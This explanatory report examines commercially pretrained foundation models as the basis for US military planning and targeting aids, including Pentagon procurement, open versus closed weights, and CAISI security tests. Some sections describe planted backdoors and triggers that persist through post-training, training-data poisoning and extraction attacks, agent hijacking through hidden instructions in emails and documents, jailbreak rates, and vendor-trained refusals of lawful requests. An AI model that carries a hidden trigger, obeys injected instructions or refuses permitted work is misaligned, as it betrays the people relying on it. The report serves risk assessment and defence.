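# Commercially pretrained foundation models as bases for military decision aids

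## How commercial models came to underlie military decision aids

A military decision aid is software that summarises, predicts or recommends for a commander or an analyst, who still decides. Older aids did one job each, such as tracking aircraft or scheduling cargo. Many newer ones are built on foundation models, which are large AI models that a company trains on broad data and other people then adapt to many tasks. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok are familiar products built on such models. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI made them for programmers, office workers and the general public, and the armed forces later became one of many customers.

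Since 2025 the Pentagon has bought access to commercial foundation models on a large scale, combined them with its own data and software, and given the resulting tools to people who plan operations and select targets. Some of a tool's behaviour results from decisions the military made and can revisit, and the rest from decisions a vendor made months or years earlier, using data the military cannot audit. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of how a model is developed.

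### Three stages of training

A model is a file of numbers called weights, which start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model in small pieces called tokens (words or parts of words). The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training software then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This reduces the sum of −log p(next token | all the tokens before it) across the whole dataset.

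This exercise alone, repeated over trillions of tokens, teaches the model to write grammatically, recall facts and produce working computer code. The model also learns much of what people have written about war, from histories and news reports to novels and arguments on internet forums. These lessons come from the training data, which the vendor chooses and usually does not disclose, and nobody plans them in advance.

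A pretrained model continues text, so the vendor trains it further to answer questions. In this stage, called post-training, the vendor trains the model on examples of good answers. People or other models also compare pairs of answers, and the vendor trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Post-training largely determines the model's tone, whether it recommends one option firmly or hedges, and when it refuses requests on grounds of safety or policy. The vendor controls this stage as fully as pretraining, and has done most of it with civilian users in mind.

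The third stage, fine-tuning, is the first in which a customer can take part. The user, or an integrator (the firm or unit that assembles the finished system), trains the model further on a smaller, specialised dataset, such as several thousand past orders and staff estimates. The model goes through the same steps of predicting, comparing and adjusting as before, but on a few thousand documents rather than trillions of tokens. This can change how the model handles material that resembles those documents, but may leave much of what it learned in the earlier stages unchanged.

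An integrator that holds a model's weights can fine-tune it freely, while one that uses the model on the vendor's servers can fine-tune it only as the vendor's service permits. Secrecy also limits fine-tuning. James Mazol, the deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told a conference in September 2026 that the Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data with computing power from commercial data centres. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the department has asked Congress to fund "AI Arsenal", a programme of government-owned, contractor-operated data centres, partly for this reason. While secure computing remains scarce, integrators have good reason to adapt a model without changing its weights.

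### A planning aid, part by part

In an imaginary example, an officer at a regional headquarters must reinforce an island garrison within ten days. The officer asks a planning aid for three courses of action, which are outline plans that set out which forces do what, in what order and at what risk. The aid searches the command's files for the current readiness of ships and units, and calls a separate program to calculate sailing times. It then drafts three options, ranks them, and displays them with links to the documents it used.

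The integrator started from a base model, meaning the model a developer builds a system on, whatever training it has already had. This one had already been pretrained and post-trained. The military or its contractor built several parts around it.

| Part | What it contributes to the draft | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Language, general knowledge, assumptions about how adversaries behave | Inherited from the vendor |
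| Post-training | Tone, firmness of advice, what the model declines to answer | Inherited from the vendor |
| Fine-tuning | The format and vocabulary of the command's own orders | Military or integrator |
| Standing instructions | Rules placed ahead of every request, such as "always give three options" | Military or integrator |
| Document retrieval | Readiness reports, maps and existing plans, looked up at the moment of asking | Military data, integrator's software |
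| Tools | Sailing times, fuel use, simulations | Military or integrator |
| Interface | What the officer sees, and which sources the officer can open | Military or integrator |

Suppose the top-ranked option puts the first ship alongside on day nine and advises a show of force on the way because the adversary will probably back down. The officer can check the nine days by rerunning the sailing-time program, and the list of available ships by clicking through to the readiness report it came from. The judgement that the adversary will back down appears on the screen in the same typeface, but it may have no document behind it. If no retrieved file supports it, the model produced it from its weights, which were shaped by pretraining data and post-training that the officer cannot inspect.

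The military can contribute a large share of such a tool. During the 2026 war with Iran, technical experts working alongside the staff of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, prototyped dozens of applications, as Vincent reports in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (2026). This work belongs in the lower rows of the table. It can determine whether a tool is useful to the staff, but it doesn't change the top two rows.

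### Office use on unclassified networks

The Pentagon first tried its own models. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that about 80,000 of its people used generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration, much of it on what Mazol called "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and other places. The Pentagon then turned to the market, and in 2025 it announced separate contracts with four leading developers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI), each worth up to $200 million. The contracts covered access to language models, cloud infrastructure and "agentic workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of steps by itself, as Vincent recounts in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026). Because the $200 million was a ceiling, the contracts are better evidence of the Pentagon's intent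 than of its spending.

GenAI.mil followed in December 2025, as a portal where service members, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial models for office work. Google's Gemini came first, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on August 31, 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all three are authorised at Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest level for sensitive unclassified data. The ChatGPT version is meant for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

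Sources disagree on how many people use the portal. Mazol said in September 2026 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, and that about half a million seemed to do so nearly every day. Two days later, a Defense One headline, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026), credited that figure to a top defence official. The two figures cannot both be current, because one week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever logged in. Mazol's is more likely to be out of date, since *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) had reported nearly the same total at the start of July. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) gives a figure of 3 million users, which matches the number of people entitled to use the portal. Even on the lowest of these counts, use of generative AI in the department grew about twentyfold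 in under two years.

Login counts are a weak measure of reliance, though. One official told Vincent, for *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil offered no programming interface, no link to the email inbox and no way to build agents. But another senior official had said earlier in the year that staff had already built 100,000 agents on the portal. Evidently, either access varies or the two officials meant different things by "agent".

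### Operational use

The central operational system is Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that grew out of Project Maven, which began about a decade ago. It combines object detections from drone video, satellite images, troop records, and logistics and supply data in one view for commanders. A Marine Corps message describes it as a government-owned, contractor-operated commercial platform that holds the department's own data (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling of the Palantir contract to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, which gives a system an established place in the defence budget. From October 1 the Marines extended accounts to authorised personnel at every level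 of command.

The campaign against Iran that the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury sped this up. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the campaign. Cameron Stanley, the head of the Pentagon's AI office, said that the system helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. (The office became the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to Newsroom America.) Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. Stanley says in Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems.

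None of these numbers measures the use of foundation models. Much of Maven's work, such as picking out vehicles in drone footage, is computer vision, and a user could work all day from a map of detections without using a chatbot. But Maven also includes commercial language models. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than the Anthropic model they had used before, and found Grok much faster than either. He added that each had different attributes depending on the mission. In terms of the planning aid above, the Pentagon had replaced the top two rows of the table and kept the lower ones.

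In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) writes that the US military used AI in the Iran campaign to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets. Agahi points to Minab, where a strike on February 28 hit an elementary school and killed over 150 people, including at least 123 children, as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without adequate checks on the underlying intelligence. This criticism would apply whoever had trained the model, but it bears particularly on commercial models when the model itself supplies the unchecked element, such as an assumption that an adversary will probably back down.

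Thunderforge is the closest real counterpart to the imaginary planning aid. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, announced it in March 2025. Scale AI leads the work. Its partners, according to Defense One (2025), include Anduril, whose Lattice software combines data from drones and other sensors, and Microsoft, which supplies language-model software. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the system went first to the Indo-Pacific and European commands for campaign development, theatre-wide resource allocation and strategic assessment, with wider use to follow if it met expectations. The announcement, as quoted by MeriTalk, describes AI agents that simulate scenarios and "refine proposed courses of action".

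There is little evidence of how well it performs. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* advertises the company's own guide, promising the time saving in the title and results from the two commands inside the guide. A vendor's advertisement is weak evidence for such an exact figure, and faster planning would be little evidence that the plans were good.

The broadest step came in May 2026, when the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". Anthropic, then in open dispute with the department over limits on the use of its models, was not among them. The agreements cover more than one base model, but not necessarily eight, because several of the companies mainly supply chips or cloud servers. Michael has said that relying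 on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any vendor may fall behind.

The distinction between office and operational use therefore depends partly on which network a model runs on, and it is shifting. Mazol said the department would extend frontier models, the most capable on the market, from its unclassified network to the secret and top-secret networks and into special access programmes, its most closely held compartments. A staff officer who drafts a logistics annex on GenAI.mil is already doing operational planning, though only with unclassified material.

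### In and near nuclear command

Much less information is public about nuclear command, and it helps to distinguish the launch decision, the warning of an attack, and the planning around both.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or executing a nuclear launch. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* calls this nonbinding understanding encouraging. The heads of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces, have taken the same position. General Anthony Cotton spoke in October 2024 of keeping "a human decision in the loop", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World*. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has said that AI will not replace humans for key decisions.

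Warning systems already use a good deal of automation, but the documented examples are narrow. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks by judging from an object's speed, shape and altitude whether it is likely to be a missile. Such a classifier does one job on sensor data and is not a foundation model. The Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to find threats that analysts might miss, which could use either narrow classifiers or a foundation model. TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years* reports a use further from command decisions. The Air Force wants a single AI interface to the missiles' maintenance data, which is now scattered across 60 disconnected systems.

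Planning seems the most likely place for commercial models to arrive, if they have not already. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that Correll favours decision-support tools and wargaming systems that quickly model missions at the strategic level, which is close to a description of Thunderforge. Mazol has said that the Pentagon is pushing Maven out "to all the commands", which include Strategic Command. Taken literally, this means officers who plan nuclear operations have or will have accounts on a platform that contains ChatGPT and Grok, but that is an inference from a general remark and has not been publicly confirmed. It is not publicly known whether any commercial foundation model has helped to draft or assess a nuclear plan, which model it would be, or who tested it for that purpose.

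Critics think the official assurances cover the wrong part of the system. The Arms Control Association warns that AI across the wider command system may give leaders false confidence in the information that reaches them. Boguslaw (2026), in *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, argues from government documents, contracting records and commanders' statements that the AI behind the Iran strikes is coming to the nuclear arsenal. He is concerned about "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop an enemy's missiles before they fly. An aid that predicts a launch, or proposes a strike to prevent one, could push towards escalation even if a human still makes every decision. This argument assumes only that a decision aid influences the person it advises, as it is meant to, so it does not depend on every detail of Boguslaw's reading of the contracts.

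Building a military decision aid on a commercial model carries several risks. Someone may have planted hidden behaviour in the base model that stays dormant until a certain input, the trigger, appears. A planning aid with such a flaw could draft sound options for months, then draft bad ones when it encounters a particular phrase. The model may also have unintended tendencies, such as a bias towards escalation learned from its training data. It may refuse a lawful military request because its vendor trained it for civilians. If the base model comes from a foreign company, its answers may favour the interests of that company's home country. The vendor may also change or withdraw the version that the military tested, so officers may end up using a version that has not passed those tests.

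## Choosing a base model and what the buyer can inspect

The way a buyer gets the base model largely determines how much of this they can later examine or change. A hosted model runs on vendor-managed servers, and the customer's software exchanges text with it through an interface (API). A delivered model is also closed, but its weights run inside a customer-controlled or accredited environment that the vendor cannot enter. An open-weight model is a file that anyone may download. The state or one of its contractors can also pretrain a model itself.

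| | Hosted closed model | Delivered closed model | Open-weight model | State or contractor pretrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The vendor | The vendor, with a copy in the accredited environment | The buyer, and anyone else who downloads them | The state or the contractor, depending on the contract |
| Who can change them | The vendor, at any time | The vendor, by supplying a new version | The buyer, in its own copy | Whoever holds them |
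| Can the buyer read the weights? | No | Only if the contract allows it | Yes | Yes, if the contract secures it |
| Can it read the training data? | No | No | Usually not | Yes, if the contract secures it |
| Can it read the training code? | No | No | Sometimes | Yes, if the contract secures it |
| Evaluation reports | The vendor's, plus the buyer's own tests | The vendor's, plus the buyer's own tests | The developer's, outsiders' and the buyer's own | The builder's and the buyer's own |
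| Fine-tuning | Only through the vendor's service | Only if the contract allows it | Yes, within the licence | Yes |
| Capability given up | None while the connection holds | Little at first, more as the copy ages | Roughly three to seven months on most measures | Unmeasured, probably the most |

A buyer cannot tell which column applies from the brand name or the network's classification. Vincent notes that deployment methods at the Pentagon differ from one workspace to another. Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* reports that when OpenAI agreed in early 2026 to put its models on classified networks, its national security lead, Katrina Mulligan, said the contract limited deployment to a cloud API. She presented this as a safeguard because it stops anyone from building the models directly into weapons or sensors. It also means that a customer on a classified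 network may never hold the model file.

A buyer may have a model's weights on site but no right to open the file. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, says closed developers are unlikely to let other firms modify their weights. A buyer who expects to adapt the model should therefore make sure the contract specifies who may copy, read and alter the file.

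Government agencies can already buy open-weight models in packaged form. *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies* (Edwards, 2026) describes a product that lets US agencies deploy and control open models in their own environments, starting from the chipmaker NVIDIA's Nemotron family.

A national model may still depend on an outside developer's decisions. Ruitenberg (2026) reports in *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* that the French Army has developed its own language model for staff officers, Berthier. An army could truthfully say this whether it pretrained a model from random weights or fine-tuned someone else's open-weight model, but only pretraining would free it from an outside developer's choice of data. In South Korea, Lee (2026) reports in *AI model rivalry expands into defense sector*, Naver Cloud and NC AI are offering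 the military their own models. Buying from them keeps the developer under Korean law, but the armed forces still inherit a company's decisions unless they also obtain its data and records.

### What a buyer can learn from the weights

A buyer who downloads an open-weight model gets all its weights but cannot tell from them what the developer trained it on, partly because the model is much smaller than its training text. A model with 20 billion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up about 10 gigabytes. A trillion tokens of text, at roughly four bytes a token, take up about 4,000 gigabytes, and developers often use many trillions. The weights can store some passages word for word, but they mostly hold the combined effect of the adjustments made as the model trained on the text.

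Training also cannot be run backward. A developer computes the finished weights as θ = T(D, s), where D is the dataset and s is everything else that affects the result, such as the random starting point and the order of the documents. Nobody can compute D from θ, and many different datasets would produce models that behave alike in any practical test. If somebody slipped 300 documents into D, nearly every weight would end up slightly different, but the buyer has no clean copy for comparison.

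*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) describes two kinds of attack that can reveal parts of a model's training data. Membership attacks test whether a particular item was in the data, and extraction attacks draw the data out of the model's answers. Some of these attacks need only API access. They are useful to a spy, who may need only a few real names and addresses, but less useful to an auditor who needs assurance that something is absent, because failing to extract a document is poor evidence that it was never in the data.

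Holding the weights is still very useful because the buyer can freeze the model, test it offline as often as it likes, and study the model's internal activity when an answer goes wrong. CSIS notes that access to weights is often crucial for diagnosing failures.

The buyer can also use a hash to check that it has the right file. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number, called a hash. Changing a single bit of the file gives a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the buyer's hash matches the one the developer published, the buyer has the file the developer released. A digital signature adds proof that the holder of a particular key vouched for the file.

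These checks catch tampering on a download site or a contractor's laptop. They cannot catch anything that happened before the developer computed the hash. If somebody poisoned the training data, the official release is itself poisoned and its hash will still match. A matching hash only confirms that the buyer has the file the developer released.

The hash also stops matching as soon as an integrator modifies the model. The startup EdgeRunner AI built a military model from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model by OpenAI. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company converted the weights to a 16-bit format, fine-tuned them on 1.6 million records, and compressed the result again. The finished file will not match any hash that OpenAI published. To trace it back to OpenAI's original, a buyer needs a provenance record that gives the hashes of the starting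 file, the fine-tuning data and each intermediate file, along with the software versions and settings used at every step.

Such a record should also cover the models that helped make the data. For EdgeRunner, one language model summarised the military documents, another wrote questions and answers from them, and a third graded the pairs, correcting some and discarding others. Any systematic error in those models could have passed into the 1.6 million records, and a hash of the dataset would not reveal it.

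An open-data model lets the buyer inspect the training data as well as the weights. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open weights from open source, which adds the training data and code, and names OLMo, Pythia, SmolLM and Marin as open-source families. NVIDIA's Nemotron falls between the two, since much of its data is public but not all. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the data information that the standard definition of open source requires. A Swiss public consortium has shown that a state can produce an open-data model, by training a national model on public supercomputers and releasing the weights, data and code.

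With the data, the staff of the imaginary headquarters could investigate the planning aid's prediction that the adversary would back down. They could search the training text for accounts of that adversary, see which websites supplied them, and look for a suspicious phrase that recurs across unrelated pages. But they could not read trillions of tokens, and a skilled attacker would write documents that look ordinary, so the search might still find nothing. They also could not be sure that the published dataset is the one the developer used unless they repeated the training, which would cost about as much as the original run.

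### The gap between open-weight and closed models

The usual objection to open-weight models is that they are less capable than closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap in time. It takes each open model's score on an index that combines many benchmarks and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A buyer who rules out Chinese models would therefore be about six months behind closed models instead of three.

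Other measurements fall in a similar range. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months. Its October figure for cybersecurity was six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had reported a lag of four to seven months on the institute's own cyber tests, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a visual and spatial reasoning test that used photographs of furniture assembly. Particular skills may therefore lag further than the overall indexes suggest.

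Military buyers have another reason to expect a wider gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared seventeen benchmarks and found that open models lagged by roughly eight to ten months on those with private test questions and four to six months on those with public ones. One likely explanation is that public questions leak into training data, or that developers tune their models towards them. A command's own tests are private, so the larger figure may be the better guide.

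How much the gap matters depends on the work. According to Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, either kind of model can handle tasks that take a person less than about eight hours. The underlying measure requires a model to succeed at tasks of a given length half the time, which is a low standard for an operations order but perhaps acceptable for a first draft.

Lags also compare models as they stand on the day of purchase. If an integrator takes a year to adapt, test and field a model, it is at least a year old when officers first use it, whichever kind it is. A further lag of three months matters less in such a programme than in one that changes models every few weeks.

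### EdgeRunner 20B against GPT-5

Some developers argue that specialised training can make up the difference. FitzGerald and colleagues compared EdgeRunner 20B, which can run on a good laptop, with GPT-5, then among the strongest closed models. They wrote four sets of questions with answers from official doctrine or, for the cyber set, from a former Army cyber expert. Each model answered at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long it works before replying. Another AI model, Atla Selene 1, marked the models' answers.

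| Test set | Questions | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms | 180 | Tie | Tie | EdgeRunner better |
| Combat medic | 446 | Tie | Tie | GPT-5 better |
| Cyber operations | 142 | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | GPT-5 better | EdgeRunner better | EdgeRunner better |

FitzGerald and colleagues call this parity and write that, apart from the two losses, their model matches or exceeds GPT-5 "with 95%+ statistical significance". That overstates the result, because a tie means only that chance could explain the difference, which happens easily with 142 questions. At medium effort on the cyber set, EdgeRunner made 39% more errors than GPT-5, but the standard error was 56 percentage points, so the two models could be equal or far apart. Showing parity would require a test designed to rule out differences above an agreed size.

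The large general set is more informative. On it, EdgeRunner made about 5% fewer errors than GPT-5 at medium and high effort and about 5% more at low effort, which is a strong result for a model of its size. But this result may not generalise, because on the medical set EdgeRunner made about 70% more errors than GPT-5 at high effort.

The results warrant caution, partly because all the authors work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells the system. The company keeps the test questions secret on national security grounds, though it invites US service members and civil servants to audit them. It published only relative errors, so 50% more mistakes could mean three in a hundred instead of two, or thirty instead of twenty. The pipeline that generated the training records also helped generate three of the four test sets, using different prompts. Three Army officers vetted those questions and the team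 removed near-duplicates, but the fine-tuned model may still have benefited from familiar phrasing. The model did not win any comparison on the cyber set, the only one that a human wrote from scratch.

The fine-tuning did little measurable harm to general ability. On six public benchmarks at three levels of effort, EdgeRunner did significantly worse than the original gpt-oss-20b in one of eighteen comparisons, about what chance alone would produce. But an integrator can also ruin a model by changing its weights. In three other runs that differed only in learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the lowest rate left the model with 35% more errors on combat arms than the final EdgeRunner. A rate five times higher gave 163% more, and one ten times higher gave 515% more.

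Both base models were sixteen months old by December 2026, so the experiment cannot show how a small military model would compare with current leading models such as Claude Fable 5.2. It is better evidence about the method of cheap specialised training, which in 2025 brought a small model close to a much larger one on many questions of doctrine. Even without that training, a small model released today may equal GPT-5, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that run on consumer graphics cards catch up with the frontier within a year.

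### The argument for insulating military systems

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker think the military may need to avoid commercial foundation models altogether. Khlaaf and West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and Whittaker works at the messaging service Signal. Their main concern is the use of these models for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR).

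1. The software and chips behind AI are familiar technology. What is distinctive about a model is its training data, which act as its specification.
2. Commercial training data include personal information, scraped from the web or bought from data brokers, and this information is also useful for finding and targeting people.
3. No available method reliably keeps that information from users who want it. Attackers can extract it through an API, so keeping the weights secret offers little protection.
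4. Commercial models give an enemy new ways into military systems, through hostile inputs, poisoned web pages, hidden behaviour, and dishonest workers among those who label data or score answers. Later fine-tuning and safeguards may not stop such attacks.
5. Military and safety-critical systems require traceability, meaning documentation of every component throughout development. Commercial developers do not provide it for their data and labour.

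They conclude that it "may be necessary" to insulate military systems and personal data from commercial models.

The premises about personal data support a different remedy from the premise about traceability. If commercial models help adversaries find targets, they will still do so after the Pentagon stops using them. The remedy would be to keep personal data out of the models, which Khlaaf and colleagues also recommend. Baptista (2026) reports in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that Chinese researchers have used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train such systems, which is some evidence that adversaries benefit from commercial models. But it only concerns the models' general usefulness for training other systems, and does not show that anyone extracted personal data.

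Traceability is the stronger ground, and Mozilla's survey suggests that the problem persists two years later, even among open releases. But a commercial or academic developer could publish its data and records, while a military contractor could keep poor ones. The premise therefore supports requiring traceable models, whoever makes them. A state that pretrained a large model would also need far more text than its own archives hold. If it took the rest from the web, it would bring in the same poisoned pages.

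Khlaaf and colleagues concede that military-only models would still make mistakes and would still leak data to anyone able to observe their outputs. They recommend assessing whether such models are feasible, more accurate and better at protecting intelligence, but they do not call for building them.

### Replies from capability, cost and competition

Emil Michael has warned against depending on one vendor. According to Vincent, he told reporters that the leading developer changes every month, "maybe every week". The warning applies equally to a state that pretrains its own model, because its officers would depend on a single developer, the state itself, with no assurance that it would keep up.

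It would also have to pay for the attempt, and CSIS puts the industry leaders' spending on frontier models at tens of billions of dollars. Smack Technologies, a startup that trains AI on combat-related data, announced $32 million from investors in March 2026, according to Defense One. A sum of that size can pay for specialised training, but probably not for a general model that competes with the leaders' models.

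Smack's co-founder Andrew Markoff counters that general models lack what war planning requires, and that they cannot work out which munitions and sensors must be where, and when. This is a fair criticism of a language model working alone. But in the planning aid described earlier, a separate program calculates the sailing times, and an integrator could attach a scheduling program to a commercial model just as easily. Markoff's point that much of the relevant knowledge is in experienced people's heads and not in any manual is harder to answer, because neither a vendor nor a ministry can simply collect that knowledge.

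Local models have a clearer cost advantage when use is heavy. FitzGerald and colleagues estimated that GPT-5, at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, would cost $249 a year for someone who asked it 25 questions each working day, and $6,273 for someone who gave it 25 multi-step tasks a day instead. For all 3 million Pentagon personnel, the annual totals would be about $750 million and $19 billion. A local model has no charge per use, but the comparison leaves out hardware, electricity and support staff. Scale AI claims in *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) that a small open model fine-tuned for a Pentagon customer beat frontier systems at intelligence writing for under 1% of the cost, but it gives no details of the test.

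A local model also works without a network connection. Sherman Williams, an investor in defence startups, told Defense One that a model "85% as capable" at the tactical edge is better than GPT-5 in an unreachable data centre. He has a financial interest in this view, but his premise that a data centre could become unreachable is sound. Iran targeted an Amazon data centre in Bahrain during the 2026 war. The argument is weaker for a headquarters with reliable links, where the capability gap matters more.

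CSIS, writing when GPT-4 was its example of a closed model, makes a broader case for open models. It expects four benefits: more suppliers, competition for maintenance work, secure operation on the military's own machines, and specialised uses that large vendors neglect. It develops the maintenance argument most fully. Models need retuning as conditions change, and the Pentagon has little bargaining power if only the original vendor can do it. CSIS compares weights to the technical drawings that mechanics need to service an aircraft. The Army thought such access important enough to reject a bid for its new assault aircraft that was $3.6 billion lower, partly because the bidder had not met its requirements for open designs.

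CSIS calls its evidence preliminary and asks for studies of the actual savings. It also suggests that open weights might help outsiders find vulnerabilities, as open code does for the Linux operating system, but the comparison with Linux works better for maintenance than for security. Nobody can find a flaw by reading 20 billion weights the way a programmer can by reading Linux's code. Outsiders may still find one through testing, since they can run many more tests on an open-weight model than on a closed one. To look for the flaw's cause in the training data, they would need the developer to have published that data too.

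## Weighing where the base model was trained

The leading open-weight models come from Chinese developers, so a buyer who wants to hold and alter the weights has to decide how much the country of origin matters. An objection to a "foreign model" can rest on four concerns. The developer or its government may have planted a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that only a certain input triggers. State censorship rules may have slanted the model's answers. The model may be easier for outsiders to manipulate than its rivals. Finally, if the developer hosts the model, users' questions and documents may end up abroad. Running the weights offline removes this last risk but not the other three.

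| Worry | Developer hosts the model abroad | Buyer runs the weights offline |
|---|---|---|
| Planted backdoor | Possible | Still possible, because the weights would contain it |
| Censorship slant | In the weights, and perhaps in extra filters | The filters disappear and the slant in the weights remains |
| Weak security | Present | Remains, though fewer outsiders can reach the model |
| Data sent abroad | Present | Removed |

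The data risk of hosted services is well documented. The House Select Committee on China reported in *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) that the app of the Chinese developer DeepSeek sends data to China. Chinese intelligence laws authorise the Communist Party to obtain data from companies based in China, according to the Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek*. An officer who typed the island garrison problem into such an app would disclose the island, the deadline and the ships. The same question put to a downloaded copy would stay on the command's machines, because a file of weights cannot open a connection by itself.

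Some releases come with program code for running the model, which the integrator still has to review like any other foreign software. The integrator also has to secure any agent that can send email or run commands, because it may leak data if someone manipulates it, wherever its weights came from.

### The missing backdoor

As of December 2026, nobody has publicly shown a deliberately planted backdoor in a major released model, Chinese or American. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has an office whose job includes looking for one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The office now has a new name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists "the possibility of backdoors" in adversaries' systems among the things the office assesses.

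The lack of a public case of a backdoor offers limited reassurance, because testers can rarely guess the trigger an attacker chose. Recent official tests also had other aims. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint British and American test from July 2026, covered only hacking ability and the safeguards against it. A buyer also cannot count on further training to remove a backdoor. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that triggers planted in experiments outlasted a developer's own training.

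### CAISI's tests of security and slant

There is much more evidence on security. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises a September 2025 comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some tests concerned agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. CAISI also tested jailbreaking, in which the user words a request to get around the model's refusals. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests,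 compared with 8% for the American models.

Hijacking is a more serious problem than jailbreaking for a military aid. Jailbreaking requires a user who wants to misuse the model, and a command can discipline its own officers. But an adversary could hijack an intelligence aid just by writing text that it reads, such as captured documents, intercepted messages or foreign news, which reach the aid even on an isolated network.

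This weakness varies among Chinese models. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers used 31 public hijacking attacks to pursue four malicious tasks through emails, calendar events and documents. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. They also ran an automated system that tailored attacks to each model. The system needed more attempts to hijack GLM-5.2 than to hijack the other open-weight models, but fewer than to hijack closed American models.

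Part of that remaining gap may come from how the models were tested rather than where they were trained. CAISI ran GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers but tested the closed American models as the public receives them, with the vendors' runtime filters on. An integrator who downloaded an American open-weight model would also start without those filters.

CAISI measures censorship by asking politically sensitive questions and counting how often the answers agree with Chinese Communist Party talking points. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading talking points as the American models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports rates of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models.

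The language of the question made a larger difference for Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI of Beijing released in November 2025. CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A buyer who tests only in English could therefore miss most of the slant in an aid that analysts will use on Chinese-language material. These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones for DeepSeek because CAISI had since enlarged its question set.

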